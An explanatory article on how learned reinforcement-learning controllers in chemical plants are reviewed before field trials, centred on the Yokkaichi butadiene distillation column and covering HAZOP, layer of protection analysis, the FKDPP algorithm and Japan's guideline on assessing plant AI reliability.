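# Safety assessments before field trials of AI control in chemical plants

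## What is a learned plant controller, and what is checked before one is switched on?

A learned plant controller is a computer program that sets valves or other equipment in a chemical plant using a rule produced by machine learning. In ordinary plant control, an engineer writes that rule. Since 2022 a few companies have let learned controllers act on running equipment, beginning with a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese firm that supplied the controller, called it a world first, based on its own market survey. Such equipment often holds flammable or toxic material, so a plant normally puts control changes through several safety reviews before they go live. Understanding what those reviews contain, and how much of them outsiders get to see, requires some knowledge of how a column runs.

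### One column and its instruments

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. A heater called the reboiler boils liquid from the bottom, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays, bubbling through the liquid that is flowing down. On each tray, the substances that boil easily tend to leave with the vapour while the others stay in the liquid. At the top, a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid returns to the top tray (the "reflux") and the rest leaves as product. The liquid that is harder to boil collects at the bottom.

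One such column has an unusually detailed public description because it caused a disaster. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, explains how the column worked in the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The column, at a Texas refinery, was 52 metres tall and had 70 trays. A hydrocarbon mixture entered near the middle. A pump circulated the bottom liquid through a furnace, which served as the reboiler, and a valve on a side line controlled how fast the heavy product left.

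The column's level is the depth of liquid at its bottom. It rises whenever more liquid arrives than leaves. If it falls too low, the pump can run dry and the heater tubes can overheat. If it rises too high, liquid drowns the trays and separation stops. If nobody notices, the column can overflow, as the Texas City tower did during a startup on 23 March 2005. Feed ran into the tower for about three hours before any heavy product flowed out. The level transmitter covered only a short span near the bottom, and its reading was wrong. At 1:04 p.m. it showed a level of 2.4 metres and falling, when the true level was 48 metres. Ten minutes later liquid spilled into the pipe at the top and the relief valves opened. The liquid then overwhelmed a disposal drum, shot out of an open stack and exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal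 BP America Refinery Explosion*.

Even much smaller swings cost money. The Yokkaichi column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at similar temperatures. An unsteady liquid level can spoil the product, and too much steam in the reboiler wastes energy, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by the vendor, Yokogawa.

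Keeping the level steady is a job for the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that runs a plant's ordinary automatic control, alarms and operator commands. The transmitter sends it a reading, and the DCS sends a command back to the valve. The valve opening is a manipulated variable, meaning a quantity that the controller sets directly. Most loops of this sort use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which works from the error *e*, the gap between the target and the measurement:

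valve command = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (the sum of *e* over time) + K₃ × (the rate at which *e* is changing)

An engineer chooses a PID loop's three constants and can roughly predict what the loop will do. Advanced process control works above the PID loops, using a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond and then giving the loops new targets. Yokogawa, which had an alternative to promote, says that PID copes poorly with several disturbances at once, and that advanced process control copes poorly with rapid vaporisation or big changes in composition. Where both fall short, operators make the adjustments themselves. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators at Yokkaichi were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

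Other equipment protects the plant when control fails. An alarm alerts an operator to act. An interlock is fixed logic that shuts equipment down or blocks an action once a reading crosses a limit. A safety instrumented system does a similar job, bringing the plant to a safe state with its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the DCS. Relief valves open under pressure without a computer. This separation matters. The Texas City tower had one high-level alarm that depended on the transmitter and another on an independent switch. The first sounded in the small hours, early in the filling, but the second never sounded.

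### How a controller learns, and who moves the valve

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score. The program observes the state of the plant (levels, temperatures, flows), picks an action, and receives a number called a reward. For a column, the reward might go up when the level is near its target and the product meets specification, and down when steam use rises. Over many trials, the program adjusts its rule for choosing actions, called a "policy", to raise the total reward over time, not just the next one. Experimenting this way on a tower full of butadiene would be too dangerous, so developers train the program on a simulator. The controller is therefore not trained to protect anything the reward leaves out, or to handle conditions the simulator models incorrectly. A reviewer usually can't read the finished policy the way an engineer reads three PID constants, and has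 to judge it by watching what it does.

A plant can use a learned controller in two ways. In advisory mode, the program proposes a setting and an operator decides whether to enter it. In closed-loop control, the program's output goes to the plant without anyone approving each move. The program may then write a target for a PID loop or set the valve itself, as at Yokkaichi. Engineers can add an output limit, a fixed rule that keeps the commands within a permitted range.

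In advisory mode, an operator is supposed to review each of the controller's proposals before it is carried out. A decision every 15 minutes means 96 a day, and an operator who has accepted several hundred sensible proposals may not check the next one carefully. In closed-loop control, the controller acts without approval, and the operator monitors it and has to notice that something is wrong before stepping in.

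### The checks before a change goes live

The paperwork usually begins with management of change, the formal review of a modification to a hazardous process before anyone makes it. The review is recorded on a signed change form. The US workplace rule, the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires the employer to settle the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Guidance from the US workplace safety agency, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, counts "computer program revisions" and altered alarms or interlocks as changes. By that wording, a new learned controller needs a form, and a natural reading is that each retrained version does too. A minor, well-understood change may need only a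 checklist. For a complex one, OSHA suggests a proper hazard evaluation, which uses analytical methods.

The best known of them is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of roughly five to eight people goes through the plant diagram one section at a time and combines each quantity with guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse". "More level", for example, means that the level is too high. The team then asks what could cause that, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), from Australia, call for an experienced chairperson who is independent of the operator, and a named person responsible for each action. The team produces a worksheet with one row per cause, and a report with the findings and the action list. Many teams record only the rows that need action. The department accepts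 this but still wants the safeguards recorded, so that nobody later removes one out of ignorance.

In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst assumes that a part, such as a valve, transmitter or network card, has failed and traces the effects. The record sheet lists the failure mode, how anyone would detect it, its effects and how the safety systems would respond. The NSW Department of Planning warns that the method is poor at finding combinations of failures. It also seems poorly suited to a learned controller that runs as trained but picks a bad valve position, since no part has failed. A HAZOP can catch that case because it starts from the abnormal level and works back to the cause. For complicated control computers, the department suggests a separate computer HAZOP, partly because one failed input/output card can disable several control loops at once.

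Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) assesses whether a plant has enough safeguards against a single accident scenario from the HAZOP. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, describes the steps: estimate how often the initiating event occurs, identify the independent protection layers, estimate how likely each is to fail when needed, and combine the figures. The result is a calculation sheet for each scenario. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, the consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped originate LOPA, insist that an analyst cannot use the method unless the layers are independent. By their rule, two ordinary control loops count as two layers only if they have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. A learned controller that works through the DCS probably shares several of these with the DCS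 alarms.

The final check before a new or modified process runs is the pre-startup safety review. According to the CCPS glossary, it must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that procedures are in place and adequate, that the plant has done the hazard analysis or management of change, and that the operators have finished their training. The usual record is a signed checklist. The review is meant to prevent startups like the one at Texas City, where CSB investigators concluded that nobody should have started the tower, given known faults in its level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve. The day before, a supervisor had told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms because there was no time.

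### Illustrative HAZOP rows

The rows below are invented examples for a simplified version of the Texas City tower. Feed enters the tower steadily, one valve lets liquid out at the bottom, one transmitter reports the liquid level, and a separate switch sounds a second high-level alarm.

The team follows two conventions that Hiroshi Sumida, a Japanese process-safety specialist, explains in a 2025 journal issue on plant safety and AI edited by Mitomo and Shibasaki, *プロセスプラントの安全，健全性とAIの活用*. When considering a control loop failure, the team assumes the failure is hidden, meaning that the loop's own transmitter reads wrong and so raises no alarm. The team also records the consequence as if no safeguard existed, to see how bad the event could get.

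With an operator moving the valve:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence without safeguards | Safeguards to examine | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level too high | Transmitter reads low, so the operator keeps the outlet nearly shut | Liquid fills the trays and enters the top pipe; flammable release | Separate high-level switch; relief valves | Test the switch; add an interlock that stops the feed |
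| Level too low | Operator opens the outlet too far, then turns to another task | Pump runs dry; heater tubes overheat | Low-level alarm and operator response | Add an interlock that cuts the heat when flow stops |

With a learned controller moving it:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence without safeguards | Safeguards to examine | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level too high | Transmitter reads low, so the controller keeps the outlet nearly shut | As above | Separate switch; operator stops the controller; relief valves | Check that "nearly shut" cannot persist inside the output limit |
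| Level too high | Feed composition lies outside the simulator's range; the controller picks too small an opening | As above | Both high-level alarms; operator response | Try such feeds in the simulator; hand control back outside the tested range |
| Level too low | Link to the DCS breaks while the outlet stands wide open | As above | Low-level alarm; DCS detects the lost signal | Choose a fallback valve position; test it by cutting the link |

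Replacing the operator with a program changes the causes but not the consequences, since the liquid behaves the same whatever moves the valve. A false reading can fool both a person and a program, though a person might notice that nothing has left the tower for an hour. At Texas City, noticing took about three hours. The unfamiliar feed, which can cause trouble even when every instrument works properly, has no exact counterpart in the operator's table.

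A learned controller also changes the safeguards, partly in its favour. When an operator's slip empties the column, the same operator's response to the alarm is a weak second defence. Bridges and colleagues would not count it, because they let an analyst use a given work group only once in a scenario. When the controller makes the mistake, the analyst can count the operator's response as a separate layer, but it is harder to say how much protection that layer gives. Slides from Britain's safety regulator, HSE (2016), call it "problematic" to show that an operator who both controls the process and protects it is independent. Sumida adds that the response time has to cover recognising the problem, finding its cause, choosing a remedy, carrying it out and waiting for the plant to recover. An operator who has not touched the valve for months may need longer to recognise the problem and find its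 cause.

HAZOP teams generally assume that a single loop has failed while all the others respond normally. This assumption may not hold for a controller that moves two valves at once, because it can send both the wrong way in one decision.

### Three kinds of disclosure

When companies discuss the safety of a learned controller, they may disclose any of three things. The least informative is a statement that a review took place. For example, Yokogawa's 2022 announcement lists "evaluation of safety and validity" among JSR's tasks in the trial, but that entry doesn't include the findings.

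Control Global reports that rule-based limits constrained the Yokkaichi controller, that the DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and that operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control. These are real barriers of the right kind, but Control Global does not give values for the limits, match each barrier to the accident it should prevent, or state whether any barrier shares a sensor with the controller.

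The third kind is the analysis itself, including its rows, causes and judgements. The NSW Department of Planning prints a fictitious example for a kerosene column. Its "high level" row gives a faulty level controller as the cause and a flooded reboiler line as the consequence, leaves the safeguards column empty, and recommends an alarm independent of the level controller. The fictitious team expected only that the column would stop working properly. That may be right for a small kerosene unit, but because the row is printed, anyone who has read about Texas City can question it by asking how high the liquid could climb and where it would go next.

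## How did Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials bring their controller into service?

The Yokkaichi controller took over its two valves in January 2022, about 17 months after the project began. By then it had trained on a simulator, engineers had reviewed its behaviour, and operators had spent some months entering its proposals by hand. The most candid account of these stages comes from JSR, which owned the plant at the time. On 25 March 2022, a month after the 35-day test, JSR described them at an online meeting between chemical companies and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The minutes, METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022), contain only JSR's account, but they include setbacks that JSR and Yokogawa had left out of their joint press release three days before the meeting.

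Most of the other details come from Yokogawa or from the article it sponsored in Control Global. The article draws on a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's user conference in 2026.

### Choosing the column

In 2020 Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa was looking for a plant owner willing to let the company's AI control real equipment, and METI was subsidising trials of new safety technology. Kobuchi approached Masataka Masutani, who ran production engineering at JSR. According to Yokogawa, the two men knew each other from the committee that wrote METI's guideline on the reliability of plant AI. The controller's published reliability assessment is also based on that guideline. Work started that August with Production Team 3, the group that ran the butadiene column.

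Sakura said that the plant wanted a task for the controller that still needed frequent operator action, had a clear objective and useful data, and affected quality and energy use. It did not want to replace conventional control where that worked well. The column qualified because the supply of waste heat that warmed its base fluctuated. JSR told METI that it had tried PID and advanced process control on the column, and that neither could cope with the disturbances. Operators therefore adjusted two reboiler valves by hand to use as much waste heat and as little steam as they could.

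The companies also hoped to save labour. METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on the subsidised projects, gives an expected saving of about 70 person-days a year, along with less time spent making off-specification product. Choosing this column also had a safety advantage, possibly unintended, because the staff already knew how to run it without the AI.

### How FKDPP learns

The controller learned to move the valves using Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology introduced in a 2018 conference paper. Yokogawa tested the algorithm in 2019 on a training rig of three connected water tanks, and in 2020 on a simulation of a whole plant.

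At Yokkaichi the inputs are plant measurements and the actions are settings for the two valves. The reward has to balance level, quality and steam. Yokogawa's (2023) press release on the plant's formal adoption of the controller quotes Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, calling reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The companies have not published the reward formula or a full list of the inputs, so outsiders can't tell how much the controller would let the level swing to save a given amount of steam.

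The core of the algorithm is older. In *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010), the program keeps a number Ψ(s, a), called an action preference, for each situation *s* and each action *a* available in it. After each round of learning it updates the preference:

new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r(s, a) + γ × M(next s) − M(s)

Here *r* is the reward, and γ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. M(s) is the average preference across all the actions in situation *s*, weighted by how likely the program is to choose each one. M(next s) is the same average for the situation that the program expects to follow. An action gains ground if it earns a good reward or leads somewhere promising. The preferences then determine the policy:

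probability of choosing *a* in *s* = exp(η × Ψ(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(η × Ψ(s, b)) over every available action *b*

The constant η sets how strongly the program favours the action with the highest current preference. Suppose two valve moves lead to the same situation, but one earns one point more. With η = 1 and equal preferences at the start, the probability of choosing the better move rises gradually, from 50% to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three.

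A robotics paper that uses the same method, *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022), explains where this gradualness comes from. The program maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from a baseline policy:

penalty = (1/η) × log(π(a|s) ÷ π̄(a|s))

π(a|s) is the probability of action *a* under the new policy, and π̄(a|s) is its probability under the baseline. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty helps when data are scarce, because a few misleading trials cannot overturn everything the program has learned.

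The words "factorial" and "kernel" refer to two ways of handling large numbers of possible actions and situations. If each valve has 11 possible moves, two valves have 121 combinations and ten valves have about 26 billion. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) presents a close relative of FKDPP that splits up the action space so that the program does not have to learn about every combination. With a separate set of preferences for each valve, ten valves would need only 110 numbers per situation. The usual drawback of such a split is that the program may miss some of the ways one valve's effect depends on another. The kernel part lets the program estimate the value of an unfamiliar situation from similar ones it has seen, and an approximation called Fastfood keeps the calculation manageable when there are many sensors. On a commercial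 simulator of a vinyl acetate plant, the program learned a stable policy that raised production.

Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that the algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials. Kanokogi credited this to the plant-control knowledge Yokogawa had built into it.

These equations don't enforce a safety limit. The penalty restricts how much the policy changes between rounds of training, not how far a valve moves. The probability formula gives every available action some chance of being selected, however bad it is. Only the simulator and the reward can make a dangerous move unlikely. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a follow-up paper from the same team, adds a mechanism to make each new policy at least as good as the last, but how good a policy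 is is still measured by reward.

Other reinforcement-learning methods have the same difficulty. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), hard constraints, or limits that a controller must never break, remain a major challenge in process control. Engineers can leave forbidden settings off the list of available actions or block them afterwards, but then the protection comes from the engineers' rule. At Yokkaichi, the protection came from output limits and interlocks outside the learned policy.

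### The simulator and the engineering review

JSR divided the work into steps numbered 0 to 4. In Step 0, the team used OmegaLand, a plant simulator from a Yokogawa subsidiary, to build a model of the plant from its design data, and checked the model against past operating records. In Step 1, FKDPP trained on that model, covering a month of plant time in a day. The team repeated the training several times, compared the resulting controllers with historical data, and selected the best one for the next step.

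In Step 2 the team installed the system at the plant and fed it live readings as well as two years of past data. JSR said it checked the controller's safety with the people who worked on the column. According to Yokogawa, the reviewers used the historical data to check whether the control was stable and what the controller did at the moments when problems had occurred. Control Global reports that a model received more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

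Replaying old data is useful because it shows what the controller would have proposed on a given night in 2020. It can't show how the column would have responded, because an operator did something else that night. The reviewers had to rely on the simulator or their own judgement to predict the response. The replay also covered only the problems that occurred during the two years of records.

The "hard to explain" test depends heavily on who is asking for the explanation. Plant staff later praised the controller to Yokogawa for sometimes making valve moves that "humans would never think of". Perhaps the engineers worked out why those moves made sense before approving them. Neither company has published an example of a move that the reviewers rejected or came to accept, so it is difficult to know how strict the test was.

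JSR, the plant's owner, was responsible for the review. It evaluated the AI, which Yokogawa built and maintained, and considered what safety systems the plant would need. JSR had good reason to be careful because it would bear the consequences of a bad controller. But it was also a partner in a subsidised demonstration that both companies wanted to succeed, and neither company mentions an outside reviewer.

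### Operators try the controller's proposals

In step 3, advisory mode, the controller's choices affected real butadiene for the first time, and problems appeared that the earlier steps had not removed. JSR told METI that product quality varied and that the level at the bottom of the column swung too much. The team analysed the model's behaviour and revised the model, and the control became steadier.

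The companies have given two different lengths for this stage. JSR told METI in March 2022 that it had lasted three months, but Sakura said six months in 2026. The later figure may include part of Step 2, or one of the two may be wrong. JSR gave the shorter figure within weeks of the events, which is a reason to prefer it. The difference matters because weather is one of the column's main disturbances. If the stage ran until the January switch-over, three months would have covered only autumn and early winter, while six would also have included the second half of summer.

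Yokogawa lists three questions for this part of the evaluation: whether the control was stable, whether the product stayed within specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. The second question at least had a definite answer, because the product specification must contain numbers, but the companies have not published those limits. They have also given no threshold for stability or operator satisfaction.

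The companies' accounts give no numerical threshold that a model had to meet before moving to closed-loop control. JSR told METI that the model with the least fluctuation went forward, even though its readings were still higher in places than under the operators. This comparison identified the best candidate but did not establish how much fluctuation would have been too much.

Yokogawa and JSR also needed the support of control room staff. According to METI's casebook, they held a workshop for everyone involved and addressed staff concerns one at a time, such as whether the new way of working would harm product quality. They also built an AI monitor that displayed the state of the process and a system that measured the controller's effect. Before the switch-over, they prepared a response plan for malfunctions of the AI system.

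### Thirty-five days in closed loop

The controller set the two valves itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a total of 840 hours. JSR told METI that nobody touched either valve in that time. The operators would have made about 3,360 adjustments at their old pace. They still watched the column, and some telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI. Kanokogi told Hydrocarbon Processing that a plant still needs people in the control room to monitor the AI, as it does with conventional control.

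The column went through rain, snow and sudden changes in air temperature, and its product met the standard for shipping. JSR also reported that the controller tended to run high in closed-loop control, as the team had seen it do in advisory mode, though not by enough to cause a quality problem. The press release omits this detail. JSR judged the flaw acceptable, and the product results support that judgement as far as quality goes.

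Yokogawa's claim to a world first needs some qualification. METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第２回）議事録* (2021) contains an earlier report from ENEOS Corporation, which had not yet bought JSR's rubber business, that AI had achieved automatic control of one of its own butadiene units at the end of February 2021. A year later, ENEOS described a two-day run in which nobody operated a valve. Yokogawa's test lasted much longer, and its claim covers only AI that directly changes a manipulated variable. The minutes do not make clear whether the ENEOS system did that or gave targets to ordinary control loops.

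### A new model in April 2022

After the test, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. When JSR spoke to METI in March, it still planned to find out how much equipment changes would affect the controller. By the end of April, ENEOS Materials had taken over the plant and the column had a new version of the model. Yokogawa had revised it for greater stability, using the plant's data analyses and what the team had learned about how the first version behaved.

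Other accounts make it sound as though the model had not changed. Yokogawa's 2023 press release lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications during the shutdown. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, write in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) that the model resumed operation without retraining.

The most likely way to reconcile these accounts comes from ENEOS Materials, which reported in METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回）議事録* (2023) that the AI had paused after the plant restarted so that staff could replace the model. The old model may therefore have worked well on the modified plant until it was replaced. If so, the evidence that an unchanged model can keep working after a maintenance shutdown covers a few weeks at most, and nearly all of the following year's results come from the revised model.

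Neither company has described how it tested the revised model, or said whether engineers repeated all the earlier steps or only some. A full repeat of advisory mode looks unlikely, since the new version was in service about two months after the old one finished its test. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they could return to the current model if a later one failed.

JSR told METI that the model learned on the simulator and did not need to learn on site. Donepudi and colleagues, however, describe FKDPP as "constantly learning". If that were literally true at Yokkaichi, the program running in February would differ from the one the operators had approved in January, and no review before startup could cover the changes. JSR's account fits better with the plant pausing the AI to install a new version.

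### Results and their baselines

The companies announced in March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of further testing. All the figures below come from the two companies.

| Result | Period | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No manual takeover | 35 days in early 2022 | Operators adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes |
| No off-specification product | The 35 days; Yokogawa also claims it for the year-long test | Some off-specification product before, amount unpublished |
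| About 40% less steam, with a matching cut in CO₂ | Year-long test | Steam previously used to maintain the level under manual control |
| Level within plus or minus 5% of target | Routine operation | No figure published for manual control |
| AI running more than 95% of the time | Year to March 2023 | None |

The 40% steam saving is the most impressive figure and has the clearest baseline. The controller's task was to use more waste heat, which replaces some of the steam, so the column probably doesn't need 40% less heat. Yokogawa has not published the tonnage or said whether the comparison allows for differences in weather and production between the two periods, but such differences are unlikely to explain all of a saving this large.

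The level figure of plus or minus 5% is harder to interpret because there is no matching figure for the operators, so a reader can't tell whether it is an improvement on manual control. Staff at the plant were working on a new model to bring the range down to about 2%.

The claim that operators never took over manually applies to the 35-day test. Over the following year, the AI ran more than 95% of the time, so it could have been off for up to 18 days if that figure covers the whole calendar year. Replacing the model took up some of that time. ENEOS Materials has not said what accounted for the rest, or whether operators ever switched the controller off because they disliked what it was doing.

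By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no model-related problems. When an event has not happened during a given period, a standard statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate at about three per period. Thirty-five days without a serious fault are therefore compatible with a rate of one about every 12 days, and four years with one about every 16 months. The four-year calculation also assumes that the controller stayed the same, but its model had already changed once by April 2022 and staff were later preparing another change. Process-safety reviews cover accidents much rarer than either rate, so the operating record cannot replace an analysis of what could go wrong.

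## How does Japan's guideline assess the reliability of plant AI?

Yokogawa and JSR also put their controller through a Japanese government procedure for checking plant AI and recorded the results on its standard form. The procedure comes from *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), published by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. METI, the labour ministry and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) make up the council, which issued a first edition in November 2020 and a second in March 2021. Plant owners had told interviewers that they could not trust AI with important equipment until someone had properly assessed its reliability, and one vendor had struggled to convince customers that its AI was reliable. The ministries wanted to give owners and vendors a common procedure.

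The guideline's publishers promised to keep revising it, so anyone assessing a controller today should check for an edition later than March 2021. At least one important rule, a ban on giving AI the more demanding safety functions, reflects the state of international discussion in that month.

### What a reliability assessment covers

A reliability assessment evaluates whether a machine-learning component will perform as expected in one particular plant. It covers only the risk of harm from the component's own wrong outputs, not from hardware failures, ordinary software, operating procedures or cyberattacks. A plant that changes its equipment or procedures to accommodate the AI must still carry out management of change, but the guideline does not explain how. The Liaison Council states that following the guideline is not enough to make a whole plant safe.

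The invented HAZOP rows for a learned controller illustrate the guideline's scope. The guideline is meant for errors such as the controller picking a bad valve opening because the feed is unfamiliar. A broken link to the DCS is a hardware failure, so the plant has to deal with it elsewhere. A transmitter that reads low is partly covered. The faulty instrument is out of scope, but the guideline's checklist includes whether the system can screen out abnormal inputs before the AI uses them.

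### Three layers of quality

The guideline's three-layer structure comes from a general guideline for machine learning by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a Japanese public research body.

Quality in use is what the people at the plant want from the whole system, including the parts without machine learning. For a controller, one aim might be to always keep the column within the safe limits of its equipment.

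External quality is what the AI itself must do to make that possible, such as keeping its valve settings within a range that respects those limits. It includes risk avoidance, which concerns errors that could hurt people or damage property, and performance, which concerns productivity, where a good average matters more than an occasional error. AIST's general guideline also includes fairness, which the ministries dropped because the AI would make decisions about equipment, not citizens.

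Internal quality is how well the developers built, tested and maintained the AI. The guideline divides it into eight items. The questions on the right side of the table below are examples for a distillation column.

| Item | What developers must show | Question for a column |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of requirement analysis | They know which situations the AI must handle and which it will not | Does the controller have to cope with startups? |
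| Coverage for distinguished problem cases | The data design includes risky combinations of conditions | Is there a case with heavy rain and little waste heat? |
| Coverage of datasets | Each situation has enough data, without gaps | Did training include winter nights? |
| Uniformity of datasets | Situations occur in the data about as often as in reality | Are cold snaps as common in the simulator as at the plant? |
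| Correctness of the trained model | The AI responds as expected to the data prepared for training and testing | Does the level stay in range in the test runs? |
| Stability of the trained model | It responds similarly to similar inputs it has not seen | Can a tiny change in one temperature swing the valve? |
| Reliability of underlying software | The training and operating programs work correctly | Has anyone tested the simulator itself? |
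| Maintainability of qualities in use | Quality lasts after the AI goes into service | Who retests the controller after a maintenance shutdown? |

Coverage and uniformity conflict. A dangerous disturbance that occurs once in ten years would hardly appear in a dataset that matched reality, so developers may have to include it more often than it occurs. The guideline tells developers to balance the two but lets them decide what the balance should be.

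Each item has requirements at up to three levels of strictness. For an AI retrained away from the plant, the lowest level requires developers to manage the new version's quality under the other seven items. The middle level adds regression tests, which check the new version against the original test data before it replaces the old one. The highest level also requires developers to use data from actual operation and regularly refreshed test data. These rules would apply to the revised model that went into service at Yokkaichi by April 2022.

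A developer can satisfy a requirement either by meeting it or by explaining why it doesn't apply. The second option is necessary because the checklist's numbering runs past 150 and it also has to cover AI that inspects photographs of pipes. But a completed checklist is reliable only if the explanations are sound.

### How the risk avoidance level is set

The required strictness depends mainly on the risk avoidance level, which the guideline abbreviates to AISL. To set it, the team needs to understand the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale that international standards use to grade how dependably a safety function must work, from 1 to 4 (most demanding). At SIL 1, a function that rarely has to act fails, on average, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed.

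Most plant AI would fall below SIL 1. Ordinary quality control is enough for conventional software in that range, but machine learning has no settled equivalent. The guideline therefore divides the range below SIL 1 into risk avoidance levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Risk avoidance level 1 matches SIL 1 in strictness, but meeting it does not qualify an AI as a SIL 1 safety device.

Two kinds of protection affect the result. An external safety mechanism monitors the AI's output and limits or overrides it before it takes effect. An independent safety system, such as an interlock, acts on the plant itself regardless of what the AI does.

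Section 2.2.3 sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. The team decides whether the plant's safety systems need a new SIL assessment. It can skip the assessment for now if the equipment falls outside the SIL standards, if an accepted hazard analysis has confirmed that the plant is safe, or if proven independent safety systems would keep it safe despite the AI's errors.
2. If it skips the assessment, the team looks up a level in the table below. An asterisk means that the table cannot settle the matter. The team must then go to step 4 or redesign the system, perhaps by adding an interlock or giving people a larger role.
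3. If the table gave a number, the team checks for an external safety mechanism. A suitable one lowers the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1.
4. If a SIL assessment is necessary, the team works out how much of the safety function falls to the AI. An answer of SIL 2 or above is unacceptable, and the team has to redesign the system and start again.
5. The team converts the SIL result into a risk avoidance level. SIL 1 becomes level 1. If the AI needs no SIL, the table applies, with any asterisk read as 0.2.

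| Worst harm from an AI error | AI acts directly | AI decides, a person confirms | AI informs, a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | * | * | * |
| Injury needing medical attention, or damage of ¥10 million or more | * | * | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below ¥10 million | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, but those at risk can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
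| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team chooses the table row by the worst type of harm. Direct damage includes repairs, clean-up and emergency response but not lost production. The team can usually ignore lost production, but must count it if preventing it is one purpose of the AI. The table treats every harm as highly likely, regardless of how often an error might happen. This is cautious, and it means the team doesn't have to estimate an error rate that nobody knows.

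The team may consider independent safety systems when it chooses the row. If an interlock would reliably stop the column before anyone got hurt, the harm might drop from the top row to the bottom one. The team must first confirm the interlock's reliability using the methods in the SIL standards.

An output limit counts as an external safety mechanism, and so qualifies for the reduction in step 3, only if it runs constantly and engineers designed it on the basis of a SIL assessment. If it is software, they also have to pay particular attention to its independence from the AI. A simple cap on valve movement, entered in the DCS by the engineer who installed the controller, would probably not qualify, even if it worked well.

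The risk avoidance level then determines the internal quality level that developers must achieve. Risk avoidance level 0.1 requires internal quality level 1, level 0.2 requires level 2, and level 1 requires level 3. At risk avoidance level 0, ordinary quality control is enough.

Performance has its own scale of 0 to 2. Level 0 is for exploratory projects with no set target, level 1 for targets that the developers will do their best to reach, and level 2 for targets that are essential or unusually demanding. Performance levels 1 and 2 require internal quality levels 1 and 2 respectively, and the stricter of the risk and performance requirements generally applies. A company that sets a demanding steam-saving target in the contract may therefore have to build the AI to a higher standard than safety alone would require.

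### The same controller in two modes

If a learned controller handled the outlet valve of the simplified tower in the HAZOP tables, a bad valve position could, without safeguards, lead to a flammable release and deaths. That outcome falls in the top row, which has an asterisk in every column, so the team would need a SIL assessment or a redesign whether or not an operator approved each move.

If the plant also has an independent interlock that stops the feed when the level gets too high, and engineers have shown it to be reliable, the team concludes that the worst remaining harm is a small repair costing less than ¥10 million. It then sets the performance requirement at 1 in both modes.

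| | Advisory mode | Closed-loop control |
|---|---|---|
| Column of the table | AI informs, a person decides | AI acts directly |
| Result from the table | 0.1 | Asterisk, so a SIL assessment is compulsory |
| Effect of a suitable external safety mechanism | Lowers the level to 0 | No one-step reduction, but it may lower the SIL that the AI needs |
| Final risk avoidance level | 0.1, or 0 with the mechanism | 0.2 if the AI needs no SIL; 1 if it needs SIL 1 |
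| Internal quality required | Level 1 | Level 2 or 3 |

The level changes in this case. The program and the column are the same, but the developers have to do more to show that the program is sound because there is no operator approval. If the assessed SIL were 2 or above, the team could not use the design.

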